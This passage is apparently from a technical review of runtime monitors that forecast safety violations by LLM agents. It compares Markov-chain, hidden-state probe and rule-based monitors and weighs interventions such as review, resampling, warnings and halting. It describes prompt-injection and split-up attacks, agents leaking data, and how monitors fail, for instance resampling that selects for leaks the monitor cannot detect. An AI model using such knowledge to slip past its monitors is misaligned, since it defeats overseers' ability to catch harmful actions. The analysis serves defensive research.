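F_n(high) = 0.07 + 0.93 · F_(n−1)(high)

and F_0 is 0 for both. For two steps from mild, this gives 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%.

| Steps ahead | From mild | From high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | 24% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 39% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 30% |

With more steps, both probabilities approach 100%, because the model has no state for a finished task, although real runs end. Dhodapkar and Pishori's conclusion that every agent eventually violates safety if left unsupervised depends on this omission.

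The mild level looks more dangerous than the high one because the chain mixes different kinds of task. Mild states occur mostly in communication tasks, which nearly always end in a violation, while critical states are spread over all the tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task. In communication tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps is 85% from the mild level and 97% from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging, it is below 5% from every level.

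The resulting monitor caught 36 of 38 violations in the test runs, an average of 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each action separately caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms in 38% of safe runs.

The kind of task can explain this whole result, however. These are the totals for all 357 runs:

| Kind of task | Runs | Violations |
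|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication and data-handling run would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and stop 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's rates are 95% and 12%. It may be better at choosing when to step in, but these data can't show whether it can tell which communication runs will leak, because all 100 of them did.

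The definition of a violation contributes to this, because a run counts as a violation once the agent has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. The classifier doesn't check what an email contains, so an agent that read the customer records and sent a properly cleaned summary would still count as committing a violation.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain whose states consist of yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. In 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, the next state had the stove on, which gives a probability of 17%. A transition that never occurred in the recordings would get a probability of zero, so the monitor would treat an unrecorded accident as impossible. ProbGuard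 avoids this by adding a small constant to the count of every physically possible transition.

In simulated driving, ProbGuard's longest warnings of traffic violations and collisions came 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold with no false alarms, and 38.7 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. Driving suits this method because speed and distance largely determine what happens in the next few seconds, whereas a language agent's next email depends much more on what it has just read.

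### What hidden states add

Markov monitors forecast a later state and use the forecast as an alarm, as hidden-state forecasting is meant to do. They take almost no compute to run, work on commercial models and give a reason that a person can check, but they detect only what the rules describe. A probe could in principle distinguish an email that contains raw records from one that contains a summary, and it could use signs of a decision that the agent hasn't yet acted on.

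The evidence that the extra information helps is mixed. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* compares DART with AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against hand-written rules. On familiar tools, the rules stopped every attack on all six models, while DART let through up to half of the attacks on one model. But the rules also blocked most harmless runs on two models. Rules written for one set of tools caught between 0% and 20% of attacks on another set, because a rule about posting to Slack doesn't cover sending an email. DART's direction kept an average AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 on sets of tools left out of training. The rules also never triggered on attacks split into permissible requests.

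So hidden states can help a monitor to generalise, at least for inserted instructions and split-up attacks. But a language model that reads the text could do this too. In the closest comparison, Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on TACIT's training data to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The fine-tuned model scored about 84, compared with 81 for the linear probe and 86 for the version with several layers. Training the probe took about a sixth of the time, so in this case hidden states mainly saved compute.

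The evidence lacks a comparison that tests a probe on the agent's own states, a text classifier and a Markov chain on the same set of runs, all of the same task. Without it, the case for reading the agent's internal states depends mostly on the expectation that its written reasoning will become less informative.

### Acting on an alarm

The fifth premise is that someone or something can use the warning. The software running an agent can hold the next action, ask a person, add a warning to the context, let the agent try again, or end the run.

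Human review works best when the reviewer has something to inspect. If the alarm comes as the agent is about to send an email with an attachment, a reviewer can open the attachment. If it comes four steps earlier, the agent has perhaps only read the customer records, as the task requires, and the reviewer has nothing to judge. An early alarm may be more useful for tightening the agent's permissions, for example by requiring approval for external emails during the rest of the run. The forecast helps here only if there are too many external emails for a company to require approval for every one.

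Resampling a rejected action helps if the harmful action was unlikely. If the agent would write a leaking call in 10% of samples, a new sample is safe 90% of the time. But if a malicious instruction has raised this rate to 95%, most new samples also leak, and resampling until the monitor accepts a call selects for leaks it fails to detect. If the monitor rejects 90% of leaking calls and 5% of safe ones, independently each time, two-thirds of the calls it eventually accepts would be leaks.

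Warnings can make attacks more likely to succeed. DART's reminder quotes the suspicious text, and some small models followed the quoted text. On one set of data-stealing attacks, the reminder raised the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, although the monitor had detected the attacks. Larger models mostly treated the quoted text as something to avoid. A one-line defensive reminder did little damage to harmless runs. In 32 harmless contexts, Qwen3-14B still made a tool call every time and chose the same function in 94% of cases. An operator could add such a reminder at every turn, without needing an alarm to trigger it.

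Stronger interventions prevent more harm but leave more tasks unfinished. When ProbGuard responded to an alarm by prompting the household agent again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65% and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as usual. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again.

The break-even condition from the first section, p > d/(r + d), can be used to weigh DART's benefits against its harms. On MT-AgentRisk, DART cut attack success from 84% to 25%, so it rescued about 70% of the runs that would have failed (r). It also cut the share of harmless runs without a refusal from 93% to 85%, so it ruined about 9% of the harmless runs that would otherwise have had no refusal (d). If a prevented attack is worth as much as a finished task, the monitor does more good than harm only when more than about 11% of runs would otherwise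 end in a successful attack. If a prevented attack is worth 100 finished tasks, that threshold falls to about one run in 800. Both thresholds depend on counting refusals, so they share the weakness of that measure.

False alarms are more harmful in long tasks. As Gao's calculations show, a small error rate per step adds up over many steps, and an alarm late in the run can waste hours of work if it ends the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping for programming agents by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. A monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five turns could save tokens for other tasks, but each mistaken stop lost a solution. Adding the monitor to a good method of choosing tasks changed the number solved by between −4.2 and −0.6 out of 250, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

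They then simulated better monitors to find out how accurate one must be for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds apply to saving computation, where a missed failure only wastes tokens. An alarm that holds an email for review could be useful at a much lower accuracy, provided that it distinguishes runs that leak from other runs of the same task better than chance.
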